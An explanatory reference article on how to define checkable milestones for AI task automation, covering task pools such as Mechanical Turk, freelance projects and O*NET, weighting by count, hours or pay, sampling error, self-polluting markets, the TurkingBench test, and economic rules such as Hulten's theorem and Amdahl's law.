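# Setting checkable milestones for AI task automation and judging forecasts of them

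## What a milestone for task automation consists of

A milestone for task automation is a forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a stated share of a stated set of human tasks by a stated date. A typical milestone is that AI will be able to do half of the work on a crowdsourcing market by the end of 2028. *Inside Amazon's clickworker platform* (Reese, 2016) describes how companies use such markets to cut larger jobs into small pieces and post them online for workers anywhere in the world. Amazon Mechanical Turk has been the best-known example. A milestone is meant to replace a loose expectation, such as "AI will soon do most office work", with a claim that somebody can check when the date comes. Most of the difficulty is in defining ordinary words like "task", "can" and "half".

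### Tasks and jobs, feasibility and adoption

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a marked essay or a transcribed recording. Crowdsourcing markets deal mostly in microtasks, which take seconds or minutes and earn the worker a small sum each. A job is a bundle of many tasks. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks of around 800 occupations, and much of the research on AI and work starts from it. In a 2026 study of the labor market, the AI company Anthropic gives the example of teaching, where AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. A teacher who hands the grading to a machine still has a job, so the number of automated tasks can rise a long way before any job disappears.

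Feasibility means that AI could do a task, and adoption means that people use it for that task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) told the researchers it surveyed to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if none would choose to. A task can therefore be feasible when no product for it exists. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) places a third layer between feasibility and adoption, which is what commercial tools make usable.

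The distance between feasibility and adoption can be large. By Anthropic's figures, large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while recorded use of Claude covered 33%. Neither figure is quite what a milestone needs. The 94% rests on 2023 ratings of whether a model could make a task at least twice as fast, which is a weaker condition than doing the task alone. The 33% leaves out other companies' products and gives half weight to uses in which the model only assists. A gap in this direction is still believable, because the raters had marked authorising drug refills as fully open to language models and Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. Laws, missing software and the need for a person to verify the result can all hold back the automation of a feasible task. *From Exposure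 to Adoption* (2026) found that in Europe, just under a quarter of workers used generative AI at work even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to it, compared with 1.5% in the least exposed fifth.

Adoption can also come before feasibility, when a firm deploys a system that is not ready. The two therefore need separate forecasts, and a milestone has to specify which one it covers, as the wording "AI can do" does for feasibility.

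### From single feats to shares of paid work

Early milestones were single feats. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Others chose playing chess well. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) still consisted largely of feats, such as matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition (a mathematics contest for university students), folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop, writing a song that reaches the US Top 40, and writing a story that makes the *New York Times* best-seller list. Feats are easy to picture and often easy to check, but it was much less clear what people could conclude from them afterwards.

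Steve Newman, a software engineer, tried to work out why in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay of 2023 on his blog Second Thoughts. He set four requirements for a good milestone:

1. It has a clear definition and a straightforward check.
2. It indicates real impact on the economy and society.
3. It bears directly on the question of interest and does not stand in for it.
4. It is not open to degenerate solutions.

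A milestone that breaks the third requirement is a proxy test. People wanted to know whether a computer could reason, found that hard to measure, and measured chess instead. A mechanical search through possible moves, with some rules of thumb for judging positions, turned out to play chess very well and do nothing else. Similarly, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, passed the bar exam while lacking the memory and the reliable extended reasoning that practicing law requires. Newman argues that proxies are easy to grade, and easy to pass with shortcuts that work nowhere else, because they are self-contained. A chessboard is a closed world, and an exam question includes everything the candidate needs to know about the case. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, makes much the same criticism of benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. Developers want tests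 that run automatically and often, which restricts them to clean, closed-ended tasks, and results on those carry over poorly to messy work.

A degenerate solution meets the wording of a milestone but not its purpose. For example, a program called Racter would have met the milestone "first published book by a computer program" in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of aphorisms and near-nonsense that hardly any publisher would have accepted from a human author. Newman finds the same weakness in any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time", because a single success is enough to meet it and could be due to luck or a lenient judge. Programs "passed" the Turing test as far back as the 1960s, mainly because the judges were unqualified.

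A milestone based on a share of paid work is less prone to both failures. Payment is evidence that somebody wanted the result itself, so the task is not a proxy, and a single stunt changes the share by only one task among thousands. Newman suggested measuring the percentage of requested improvements to open-source software that an AI can make, or the percentage of jobs it can handle on freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, has since built such a measure, the Remote Labor Index, with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It tests AI agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as design and data analysis. The projects have a median length of about 11.5 hours of professional work and a median price of $200.

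The word "share" matters here. In the early days of ChatGPT, Vice reported a study in which the model labelled tweets more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers at about a twentieth of the cost. The model was clearly better and cheaper at one type of task, but that result doesn't show how much of the market consisted of such tasks.

Milestones based on shares of paid work have their own weakness, which Newman calls self-pollution. The work on offer changes as AI improves. On Mechanical Turk, for example, people went from writing image captions to checking the computer's captions. Because of this problem, he thought only two of his own proposals met every requirement: doing the laundry in a stranger's house and excelling in the Putnam. The Putnam is an odd choice, since a mathematics contest has no obvious effect on the economy and looks much like a proxy. The case for shares is stronger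 than he allowed, because an author can limit self-pollution with rules about which tasks count, while no rule can make a chess game evidence about office work.

### One sentence taken apart

An example of a milestone is "AI can do half of the tasks on a crowdsourcing market, as well as the workers and more cheaply, by the end of 2028." A checkable version has six parts: the pool of tasks, the weighting, the success bar, the threshold, the date, and the person or body that decides whether the milestone has been met. The example gives a threshold and a date, but it describes the pool and the success bar only loosely and omits the weighting and who decides.

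A hypothetical market shows how much depends on what a milestone leaves unspecified. Suppose the market lists 1,000 tasks in one week: 600 image labels at 5 cents each, 300 short transcriptions at $2 each and 100 small research jobs at $15 each. Suppose also that AI can do all of the labels and half of the transcriptions as well as the workers and more cheaply, but none of the research. AI can then do 75% of the tasks, and the milestone appears to be met.

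**The pool** is the set of tasks from which the milestone's share is calculated. If the milestone's author leaves out tasks that take less than a minute, this removes the labels, and AI can do 150 of the remaining 400 tasks, or 38%. Real figures depend on their pools in the same way. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found that by the third quarter of 2025 models succeeded more than 70% of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The pool was more than 6,000 text-based O\*NET tasks that a language model could in principle address, so the figure doesn't mean 70% of all work. A pool can also disappear before the milestone's date. Goryachev, for example, reports on his personal site that Amazon has announced the end of Mechanical Turk.

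**The weighting** is the rule for how much each task counts. In the 75% figure, a 5-cent label and a $15 research job count equally. If the tasks are weighted by pay, the figure falls to 15% with the same technology. The week's tasks are worth $2,130, and those within AI's reach are worth $330.

**The success bar** is the standard of quality, reliability, cost and independence at which a task counts as done. "As well as the workers" could refer to the average worker or the best one, and it is also unclear from the sentence whether a person may check the output. Suppose 200 of the labels and all 150 of the transcriptions meet the standard only after a human check. If the bar doesn't allow such checks, AI can do 400 tasks, or 40%. Mertens and colleagues set their bar at "minimally sufficient" quality, which is reasonable but undemanding.

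**The threshold**, here a half, can be hard to verify because a check normally covers only a sample of the pool. If AI succeeds on 52 of 100 tasks drawn at random, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the true share could easily be below 50%. The closer the share is to the threshold, the larger the sample has to be to show whether AI has reached it.

**The date** is ambiguous unless the milestone defines what must happen by then. A company might release a system in December 2028 that testers do not examine until March 2029. Under the survey definition of "feasible", the milestone could be met in 2028 by a system that no laboratory builds until 2029.

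**Who decides** covers who draws the sample, who grades the output and who gives the final verdict. A developer grading its own model, a panel of experts and the clients who paid for the work could each judge the same output differently.

A question from 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, has nearly all of these parts. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The pool is the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. To clear the bar, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. The threshold is 90% of the tasks, and the date is 2100. The deciders are the institute's expert panelists, more than half of whom must agree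 that such a system exists. The definition has no rule for weighting the tasks. Because the panel can vote without anyone having run a test, forecasters are also partly predicting what experts will believe.

### Every task, every occupation, and most tasks

Surveys of AI researchers have used two end points for the scale. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor as the point at which the same holds for every occupation. The researchers told respondents to ignore aspects of work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" with both definitions.

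Respondents have placed the two milestones more than half a century apart, at 2042 and 2098 in the latest round, even though they sound like nearly the same event. These dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. Nobody knows the reason for the gap, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested one possibility in the preprint of their paper, which is that people read the question about occupations as one about adoption, although its instructions expressly excluded adoption. Specialists can make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

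"Most human tasks" falls short of both end points, and the distance depends on the wording.

| End point | Share required | Standard of quality | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most human professions", in a survey before 2016 | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | None |
| Human-level machine intelligence, in a 2019 survey | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid for the task | None |
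| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |

The 2019 survey's definition, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), comes closest to the end points, but it could be met even if no occupation were fully automatable. If there are 100 occupations with ten tasks each, and AI can do nine of the tasks in every occupation, it can do 90% of all tasks but no whole occupation. If the 900 tasks it can do instead make up 90 occupations, it can do all the work in those 90. A forecast about "most tasks" fits either case, though the consequences for workers would be very different.

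"Full automation" is a matter of degree, even for a single piece of complex work. Driverless taxi services have kept remote staff to step in when a car gets stuck, and as the cars improve, each employee can watch over more of them without the number of employees ever reaching zero. A film studio might leave almost everything to AI but keep one person to improve the script, because she adds much more value than her salary costs. The last part of the work is also often the most expensive to automate. If raising a system's accuracy from 95% to 99.9% costs more than paying a clerk to correct the remaining errors, a sensible firm keeps the clerk. A milestone that says "fully automated" is therefore not met until the last person is gone. It is safer to state how much human help the success bar allows, for example one intervention in every hundred tasks.

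## Choosing the pool of tasks to count

The pool probably matters more than any other part of a milestone, because the same system can do most of the tasks in one pool and almost none in another. Three obvious sources are crowdsourcing markets, which offer microtasks, freelance sites, which offer whole projects, and O\*NET, which has a written list of what people do in each occupation.

| Pool | What it covers | What it leaves out | How to draw a sample |
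|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced microtasks | Labelling, transcription, content moderation, web research, surveys | Physical work, client contact, work inside firms, anything that takes hours | Draw kinds of task first, then a few copies of each, over several weeks |
| Freelance projects | Finished pieces of digital work, such as an edited video | Physical work, work inside firms, continuing duties | Draw completed contracts by category, with the brief, the files and the professional's result |
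| O\*NET tasks | The main tasks of most occupations, including physical work, client contact and work inside firms | The actual files, people and circumstances, and tasks too new for the list | Draw occupations by number of workers, then tasks within each, and write a concrete case for every task |

### Mechanical Turk as a yardstick

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk to other companies in 2005, after using the system for its own operations. According to IEEE Spectrum, businesses used the service to hire freelancers for work that was easy for people but hard to automate. These customers, whom Amazon called requesters, set the price of each task, usually a few cents, and paid only for work they accepted. Workers labelled images, transcribed recordings, removed duplicate records and answered surveys. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) adds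 content moderation and government work from her own years on the site, and says more than 500,000 people signed up. In 2018, only about 2,000 were working at any one time.

This looked like a good yardstick. Each posting was a small piece of evidence that somebody still found a person better or cheaper than a machine. It came with written instructions, a price and a decision to accept or reject the result, which is most of what a milestone needs. Requesters could also send out tasks and collect answers through software, so a model could replace the worker without changing the rest of the process.

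Counting accepted work on MTurk is less useful than it sounds, because acceptance depended on the requesters' honesty as well as the quality of the answers. Krista Pawloski, who started on the site in 2008, recalls in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that requesters could refuse to pay for finished work and face no consequences.

Some tasks also had value only because a human did them. Psychologists who posted a survey wanted a person's answers, so a model's answers would have been useless to them. Pawloski once spent a day saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times, presumably because somebody needed recordings of real voices. A milestone needs a rule for whether to count such tasks, just as respondents to the surveys of AI researchers were told to ignore jury service. If 250 of 1,000 postings are surveys and voice recordings, and AI can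 do 450 of the other 750, then AI can do 45% of the pool with those 250 included and 60% without them, so the rule determines whether AI has reached a milestone of "half".

### TurkingBench

Xu, Kordi and colleagues (2024), in *Tur[k]ingBench*, built a test for AI from 158 Mechanical Turk tasks, most of which they and their collaborators had posted over the years. They filled the tasks with different questions, texts and pictures to make 32,200 instances (36,200 in the body of the paper). Each task has a real web page with instructions and blanks, the material that goes into it, and the answers that workers gave. The average page has 15.6 fields to fill in. The tasks include paraphrasing, checking facts and judging sentiment, and some involve images or video. They are a good cross-section of what language researchers bought on Mechanical Turk, but not a random sample of the market. The team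 also dropped tasks with vague instructions or missing pictures, which is reasonable for a test, although workers on a live market have to cope with both.

A model works on a page through a fixed set of actions, such as ticking a box, typing text or taking a screenshot, and the test program tells it which fields count. The scoring depends on the type of field:

- For text, the score is the overlap in wording with the closest answer from a worker.
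- For a single choice, the model's answer must match the one that most workers chose.
- For checkboxes, the score is the number of boxes that both the model and the workers ticked, divided by the number that either ticked.
- For a slider, the score depends on the distance from the workers' values.

The overall result is the average of these scores. A program that did nothing got 7.8%, because the right action is sometimes to change nothing, as when a sentence has no errors. A program that replayed the workers' own answers got 100%, which confirms only that the test software works. The best model, a version of GPT-4 that could see the page and had seven worked examples, reached 41.7%, and its text-only counterpart reached 39.3%. Qwen2, the best of the open models, scored 34.1%. The team ran the commercial models in January and August 2024, so these scores don't show what the models of 2026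 can do.

The 41.7% is also an average score, not a share of tasks done. On a page with four fields, a model might get full marks on two, a third of the marks on a set of checkboxes and nothing on a paragraph of text. Its average would be 58%, but a requester could fairly reject the page. Scores can also be too low, because a good paraphrase may share few words with any of the workers' versions. One of the researchers read 134 answers from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and agreed with 60% of them. GPT-4o's automatic scores were only 30 to 32%, although it saw less of each page in the runs that produced those scores. A test like this can give a share of tasks done only if every page gets a verdict of "done" or "not done".

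The sample is smaller than it looks, too. Xu and colleagues describe an evaluation of 20 instances from each of 20 tasks, or 400 pages. A model that misunderstands the instructions of a task will probably fail on most of its instances, so the results are not independent. The standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of instances per task and ρ (rho) measures how closely results within a task go together, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, which is only a guess, the divisor is 10.5 and the 400 pages are worth about 38 independent ones. The margin of error for a share near one half then grows from 5 percentage points to 16. Adding more kinds of task reduces it much faster than adding more copies, and this is why a sample from a crowdsourcing market should start with the kinds of task.

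The researchers also didn't run any models on 17 of the 158 tasks, which needed more complicated actions than their software offered. Leaving out tasks that the test software can't handle inflates the share of tasks a model can do. A model that can do half of the other 141 tasks and none of the 17 can do 45% of the full pool.

### When the workers use the models

A natural success bar for this pool is "as well as the workers", which assumes that the workers do the tasks themselves. In 2023, researchers in Switzerland posted a job on Mechanical Turk that asked people to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes to help distinguish typing from pasting, and ran the summaries through a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. Using both, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk,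 the human workforce it sold as AI* gives this as up to 46% of the site's workers, which is broader than the study supports, because the study covered a few dozen people on one task. Chatbots are also especially well suited to summarising, so the figure for tagging photos could have been far lower.

Still, the estimate is high enough to spoil a human baseline. If a share s of the workers hand in the model's answers unchanged, the measured gap between the workers and the model shrinks to (1 − s) times its real size. For example, suppose unaided workers get 90% of answers right and the model gets 80%. If 40% of the workers paste in the model's answers, the workers' average falls to 86% and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. A model could then meet a threshold such as "within six points of the workers" only because the workers were using it. The safest baselines are answers that people gave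 under supervision, or before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, and told existing users that the change would not affect them. In late August it announced that the service would close on 30 September. It closed that day, as In These Times confirmed in October.

The only reason Amazon's notice gives is that the decision followed "an assessment". There is little evidence that Amazon made it because AI had learned to do the work. A list of changes to Amazon's cloud services by Classmethod (2026), a company blog, shows that Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers on the same day as many other products, including several software tools for machine learning, which looks more like a general clear-out. The Next Web reports Pawloski's explanation that the site had been in decline for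 years because Amazon invested little in it and workers moved to competitors. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific all recruit people to help train models, and the market for labelled data has grown. The Next Web also suggests that the gap between people and machines has closed, but it relies on the Swiss study, which shows that workers used AI, not that requesters left because of it. AI may well have played some part, but nobody outside Amazon can tell how large a part, since the company hasn't even said how many workers were still active.

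The pool of tasks on Mechanical Turk no longer exists, so a milestone about "tasks on Mechanical Turk" needs a rule for that case, largely regardless of why the pool disappeared.

### Freelance projects

Freelance sites are still open, and their tasks are much closer to what people usually mean by work. Newman notes that customers buy anything from genealogy research to an edited marketing video. A project can take hours or days, like those in the Remote Labor Index, and the price reflects what a professional charges.

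Freelancers also ask their clients what the brief means, send them drafts and make changes. A test that gives an AI the brief and the files and then grades the result leaves out this work, which may be the hardest part of some projects. Testing it properly would mean letting an AI deal with real customers. Newman warned that such experiments would need careful monitoring, since an AI that acts on its own in the world can do harm.

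Sampling is harder here than on a microtask market. The posting shows what the client asked for, but a tester also needs the client's files and the professional's finished work, and their owners may refuse to share them. A sensible procedure is to count the completed contracts in each category, set a quota for each, fill the quotas with randomly chosen contracts and publish the number of refusals. If the owners of 40% of the projects refuse and AI can do half of the rest, the share of all projects it can do could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, because it might be able to do none or all of the missing ones. Confidential work is probably missing most often, so the sample will lean toward projects that need little inside knowledge.

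### Self-polluting milestones

In any live market, self-pollution can hold down the measured share of tasks that AI can do. In Newman's open-source example, once AI can make a requested improvement, somebody will use AI to make it, and the request leaves the list. Only work that AI can't do remains, so the measured percentage stays close to zero "no matter how far AI has progressed".

If a market has 1,000 postings and AI can do 400 of them, the measured share is 40%. Once the customers find out, they stop posting those 400 tasks and run a model themselves. Over the following months they post 400 harder tasks, none of which AI can do. The market again has 1,000 postings, but the measured share is now 0%, even though AI has not become worse and is doing 400 tasks that people used to do.

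In practice the share won't drop to zero, because customers need time to react. If AI becomes able to do another 2% of the market's tasks every month, and customers take six months to stop posting them, then about 2% × 6 = 12% of the postings are within AI's reach at any moment. If customers react within one month, the figure is 2%. A live share therefore depends on the speed of progress multiplied by the delay in adoption, so forecasters need to estimate both, and it goes down when people adopt AI faster. At this rate of progress, the share would reach a milestone of half only if customers kept paying people for about two years after AI could do the work.

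### Ways around self-pollution, and their costs

The obvious remedy is to freeze the pool by saving the 1,000 postings on one date and giving the same postings to every later model. In the example, the share then stays at 40% after the customers leave and rises only when AI improves.

Newman considered this for open-source software and found it impractical. A snapshot can preserve the requests but not the volunteers who would decide whether to accept a change, so someone else has to judge the results. The answers can also leak into the data on which developers train new models. If a model can really do 40% of a frozen pool but was trained on the answers to a fifth of it, it will score 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100% = 52% and appear to meet the 50% milestone. TurkingBench is vulnerable to leakage because its data are public. Keeping part of the pool private helps, since a model that does much better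 on the public part was probably trained on the answers.

Frozen pools also become outdated. Pawloski's first job on Mechanical Turk, in 2008, was to tag photos with keywords such as "sky" and "daylight". A pool frozen that year could contain a lot of photo tagging, and a perfect score on it would be very weak evidence that AI can do the work people pay for in 2026.

David Glazer, who commented on Newman's essay, suggested counting finished work instead, by measuring the percentage of closed requests that AI completed without human help. In the example, AI does 400 tasks and people do the 1,000 that remain on the market, so AI's share is 400 out of 1,400, or 29%. This works reasonably well for open-source software, where finished requests stay visible. On a crowdsourcing market, customers who run a model themselves leave no record, and work done by people who quietly use one counts as human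 work. The measure also tracks adoption, while most milestones are about feasibility. Its results arrive late, and it can't be used to assess a new model.

Glazer also suggested tracking the types, numbers and prices of the tasks on offer. If the price of transcription collapses while the price of video editing holds steady, AI is a plausible explanation. But prices and volumes change for many reasons. The number of tasks on Mechanical Turk fell to zero on 30 September 2026, and a forecaster who looked only at volumes would have wrongly concluded that the tasks had been completely automated.

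| Measure | Result in the example after customers react | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live pool | 0% | Stays low however good AI becomes |
| Frozen pool | 40% | Answers leak into training data, and the tasks age |
| Share of finished tasks done by AI | 29%, if somebody records AI's work | Measures adoption, late, and misses private or hidden use |
| Prices and volumes | 400 old tasks gone, 400 new ones posted | Many causes besides AI |

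For most milestones, a frozen pool with regular additions seems the best choice. The tester draws a new sample every year by the same rules, freezes it, keeps the answers private and runs each new model on all the samples so far. The milestone refers to the sample from one named year. If a model does 90% of the 2024 sample but 55% of the 2026 one, the difference also shows how far paid work has moved away from what AI can do. This method is expensive because every new sample needs fresh human results for comparison.

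### Scoring O\*NET by opinion

Using AI for a task can take it off a market, but not out of O\*NET. The list still has to change as occupations do, but far more slowly. It also covers much of the work that the markets miss. The 2016 version, used in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, 2019), had roughly 20,000 tasks, each belonging to one occupation. Examples include cutting bricks to size, for brickmasons, and selecting jurors, for lawyers. The tasks were grouped into 2,067 broader work activities.

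The drawback is that O\*NET's tasks are only descriptions. For example, it lists preparing budgets for approval as a task of chief executives, but supplies no company, accounts or deadline. To test an AI on the task, somebody has to invent a case, and the result will depend heavily on how hard that case is. Asking experts whether a machine could do the task is much cheaper.

Duckworth and colleagues did this with 156 specialists in machine learning, robotics and related fields. They chose 70 occupations, favoring large and familiar ones, and showed each expert the five most important tasks from each of five occupations. They asked, "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" The experts could answer on a scale from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today), or say that they were unsure. This produced 4,599 ratings. The researchers combined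 the ratings of each task using a statistical method that gives more weight to experts who tend to agree with the others, then averaged the results within each work activity. They then trained a model to predict an activity's score from the skills, knowledge and abilities that O\*NET lists for the occupations involved, and used it to score all 2,067 activities.

The average score was 2.65, slightly on the automatable side of the middle. Sewing clothes scored 4.00 and teaching humanities at a college scored 1.06. But most of these scores are a model's predictions of what experts would have said, and the model was not very accurate. It came within half a point of the experts' score 64.5% of the time, while guessing the average for every activity would have done so 57.5% of the time. It also gave low scores to some work machines were already doing, such as processing customers' bills.

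Even with perfect predictions, an average like this could not show whether a milestone had been met. An average of 2.5 could mean that half the tasks score 4 and half score 1, so AI can do half of them, or that half score 3 and half score 2, so every task still needs a person. Checking a milestone requires knowing how many tasks score 4, and the experts have to agree on what "automate" means. The question set no standard of quality or cost, so two experts could picture the same machine and give different answers.

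Experts can rate every task on the list, including those like bricklaying that the text-based test by Mertens and colleagues couldn't cover. But the scores depend on who gives them. In the 2019 results, programming skill was one of the three features that most reduced an activity's score, and the researchers remarked that their experts were either relatively safe from automation or misjudging their own position. Later progress in coding doesn't prove the ratings wrong, since they described the technology of 2019, but it does make them useless as a measure of what can be automated now.

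## Weighting routine tasks and high-impact tasks

The choice of weighting matters even more when a pool includes a few very large tasks. Suppose a pool has 1,000 tasks of three kinds:

| Kind of task | Number | Length of each | Pay for each | Share AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microtask | 900 | 5 minutes | $0.50 | 95% |
| Project | 90 | 10 hours | $400 | 20% |
| High-impact task | 10 | 200 hours | $20,000 | None |

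AI can do 855 microtasks and 18 projects, which is 87% of the tasks in the pool. Those tasks account for 251 of the pool's 2,975 hours of work, or 8%, and about $7,600 of its $236,450 in pay, or 3%. A company selling the system could advertise the 87% and a sceptic could cite the 3%, and both figures would be correct.

Counting every task equally suits a marketplace operator who wants to know how many postings a model could take over. Weighting tasks by hours is better for estimating how many workers AI could affect, because hours convert into jobs. The 251 hours are about six of the 74 weeks one person would need to do the whole pool. Weighting by pay estimates the wages that AI could affect.

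A question about the pace of research needs a different weighting, because a few results matter far more than all the others. Tasks should be weighted by effect, meaning the value of what each one leads to. Suppose the ten high-impact tasks are attempts to develop a drug, nine of them fail, and the tenth produces a drug worth $5 million. If every other task is worth what the customer paid, AI's share by effect is about 0.15%. However, nobody knows which attempt will succeed until long after the test. A tester could give each attempt a one-in-ten chance of producing the $5 million drug, which leads to the same share, but the weights would then be a matter of opinion.

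The weighting also determines which kind of progress is visible. If the next model can do the remaining 45 microtasks, the share by count rises to 92%, but the share by pay rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If it can do one of the high-impact tasks instead, the share by count hardly changes, but the share by pay rises from 3% to 12%.

Sampling also has to take the weighting into account. A random sample of 100 tasks from this pool has about a one-in-three chance of containing no high-impact tasks. The tester would then estimate the share by pay at around 21%, seven times the true figure. Testing all ten high-impact tasks and sampling only the rest is much safer.

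### Two meanings of "routine"

In this reference, a routine task is one that is frequent and has low stakes. Economists usually define the term differently. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if machines could do it by "following explicit programmed rules". Their examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. A task was non-routine if nobody understood its rules well enough to program them, as with driving through city traffic or reading messy handwriting on a cheque. Most adults can do these tasks easily but can't explain how.

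| | Somebody can write down the rules | Nobody can write down the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent, low stakes** | Adding up an invoice | Reading a handwritten cheque, tagging a photo |
| **Rare, high stakes** | Checking the temperature against a limit before a rocket launch | Choosing a direction for research |

Much of the work on Mechanical Turk belonged in the top right cell. Modern AI learns from examples and doesn't need written rules, so it took over photo tagging sooner than "AI will do the routine tasks first" would suggest in the economists' sense of "routine". Autor and colleagues allowed for this possibility. They mentioned that neural networks were under development, and wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers.

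A single system may do a non-routine task before a routine one. In 2023, GPT-4 could write a decent sonnet, but without a calculator it often multiplied two four-digit numbers incorrectly, a task that follows a rule children learn at school. Anyone who sets a milestone for automating "routine work" therefore has to define "routine".

### Pay and impact

Pay is much easier to look up than a task's effect, but it is an imperfect measure of that effect because it depends on how many people are able and willing to do the task as well as on what the result is worth. Workers on Mechanical Turk got a few cents for labels that went into training AI systems. A researcher's salary is usually a tiny part of the value of a major discovery, most of which goes to other people.

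Pay also changes once a machine can do the work. Suppose the price of AI's microtasks falls to one cent and the price of its projects to $10. AI's tasks now cost $189 in total, and their share of current spending drops from 3% to less than 0.1%, although AI is still doing the same 873 tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports a similar pattern for computers, whose share of US business income rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. A milestone that uses pay should therefore fix the prices at a date before AI could do the tasks.

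Jones and Tonetti also give a real example of automation growing much faster than capital's share of income. They estimate that machines and software did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, the share of income going to capital (the owners of machines, software and buildings) rose only from 35% to 42%. The 81% is very rough, because they estimated the task shares by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". Even so, it suggests that most of the tasks people did in the past, counted equally, are already automated, while workers still receive more than half of the income.

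### Hulten's rule

Pay, or more generally cost, is the right weight for estimating how much the economy gains from automation. Economists use a result called Hulten's theorem, which says that for small changes the gain in total productivity is roughly

share of total cost × saving in cost

If AI makes tasks that account for 5% of all costs 30% cheaper, the gain is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. In the pool of 1,000 tasks, the tasks AI does account for 3.2% of costs. If AI does them for a fifth of the old price, the gain is 3.2% × 80%, or about 2.6%. A forecaster who used their share of the task count instead of their share of costs would get 70%.

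*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of this rule to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. The arithmetic is easy, but economists disagree about the inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. A well-measured task share, weighted by cost, would replace one of the disputed inputs.

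The rule breaks down when the change is large. Once a group of tasks is almost free, making it cheaper still adds hardly anything, because spending on it is already close to zero. Jones and Tonetti work out the extreme case, in which tasks with a cost share of s become free and available in unlimited amounts while the output of all other tasks stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

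The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, so no amount of software can make up for having no electricians. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%.

For a larger group of tasks, the result depends heavily on σ. If AI takes over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output rises by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3, their preferred value. Output more than triples with σ at 0.75, and the gain is infinite with σ at 1. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and output rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure if σ is about 0.2.

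The case for a low σ is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti cite a review in which the elasticity between capital and labor averages 0.3, along with newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that. The falling income share of computers is also consistent with a low σ. But all this evidence comes from earlier machines, and nobody has observed a technology that can do a third of all paid work.

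### Bottlenecks

Suppose a project has ten steps that take a day each. If AI does nine of them in no time, the project still takes a day, so it gets done at most ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if people still have to do a fraction r of the original work at the old speed, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/r.

| Share of the work that AI does in no time | Greatest possible speed-up |
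|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The last tenth of the work therefore matters much more for speed than the first half. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit by a factor of ten, as much as going from 0% to 90% did, so a forecaster who sees the automated share reach 90% might wrongly think that most of the change has already happened.

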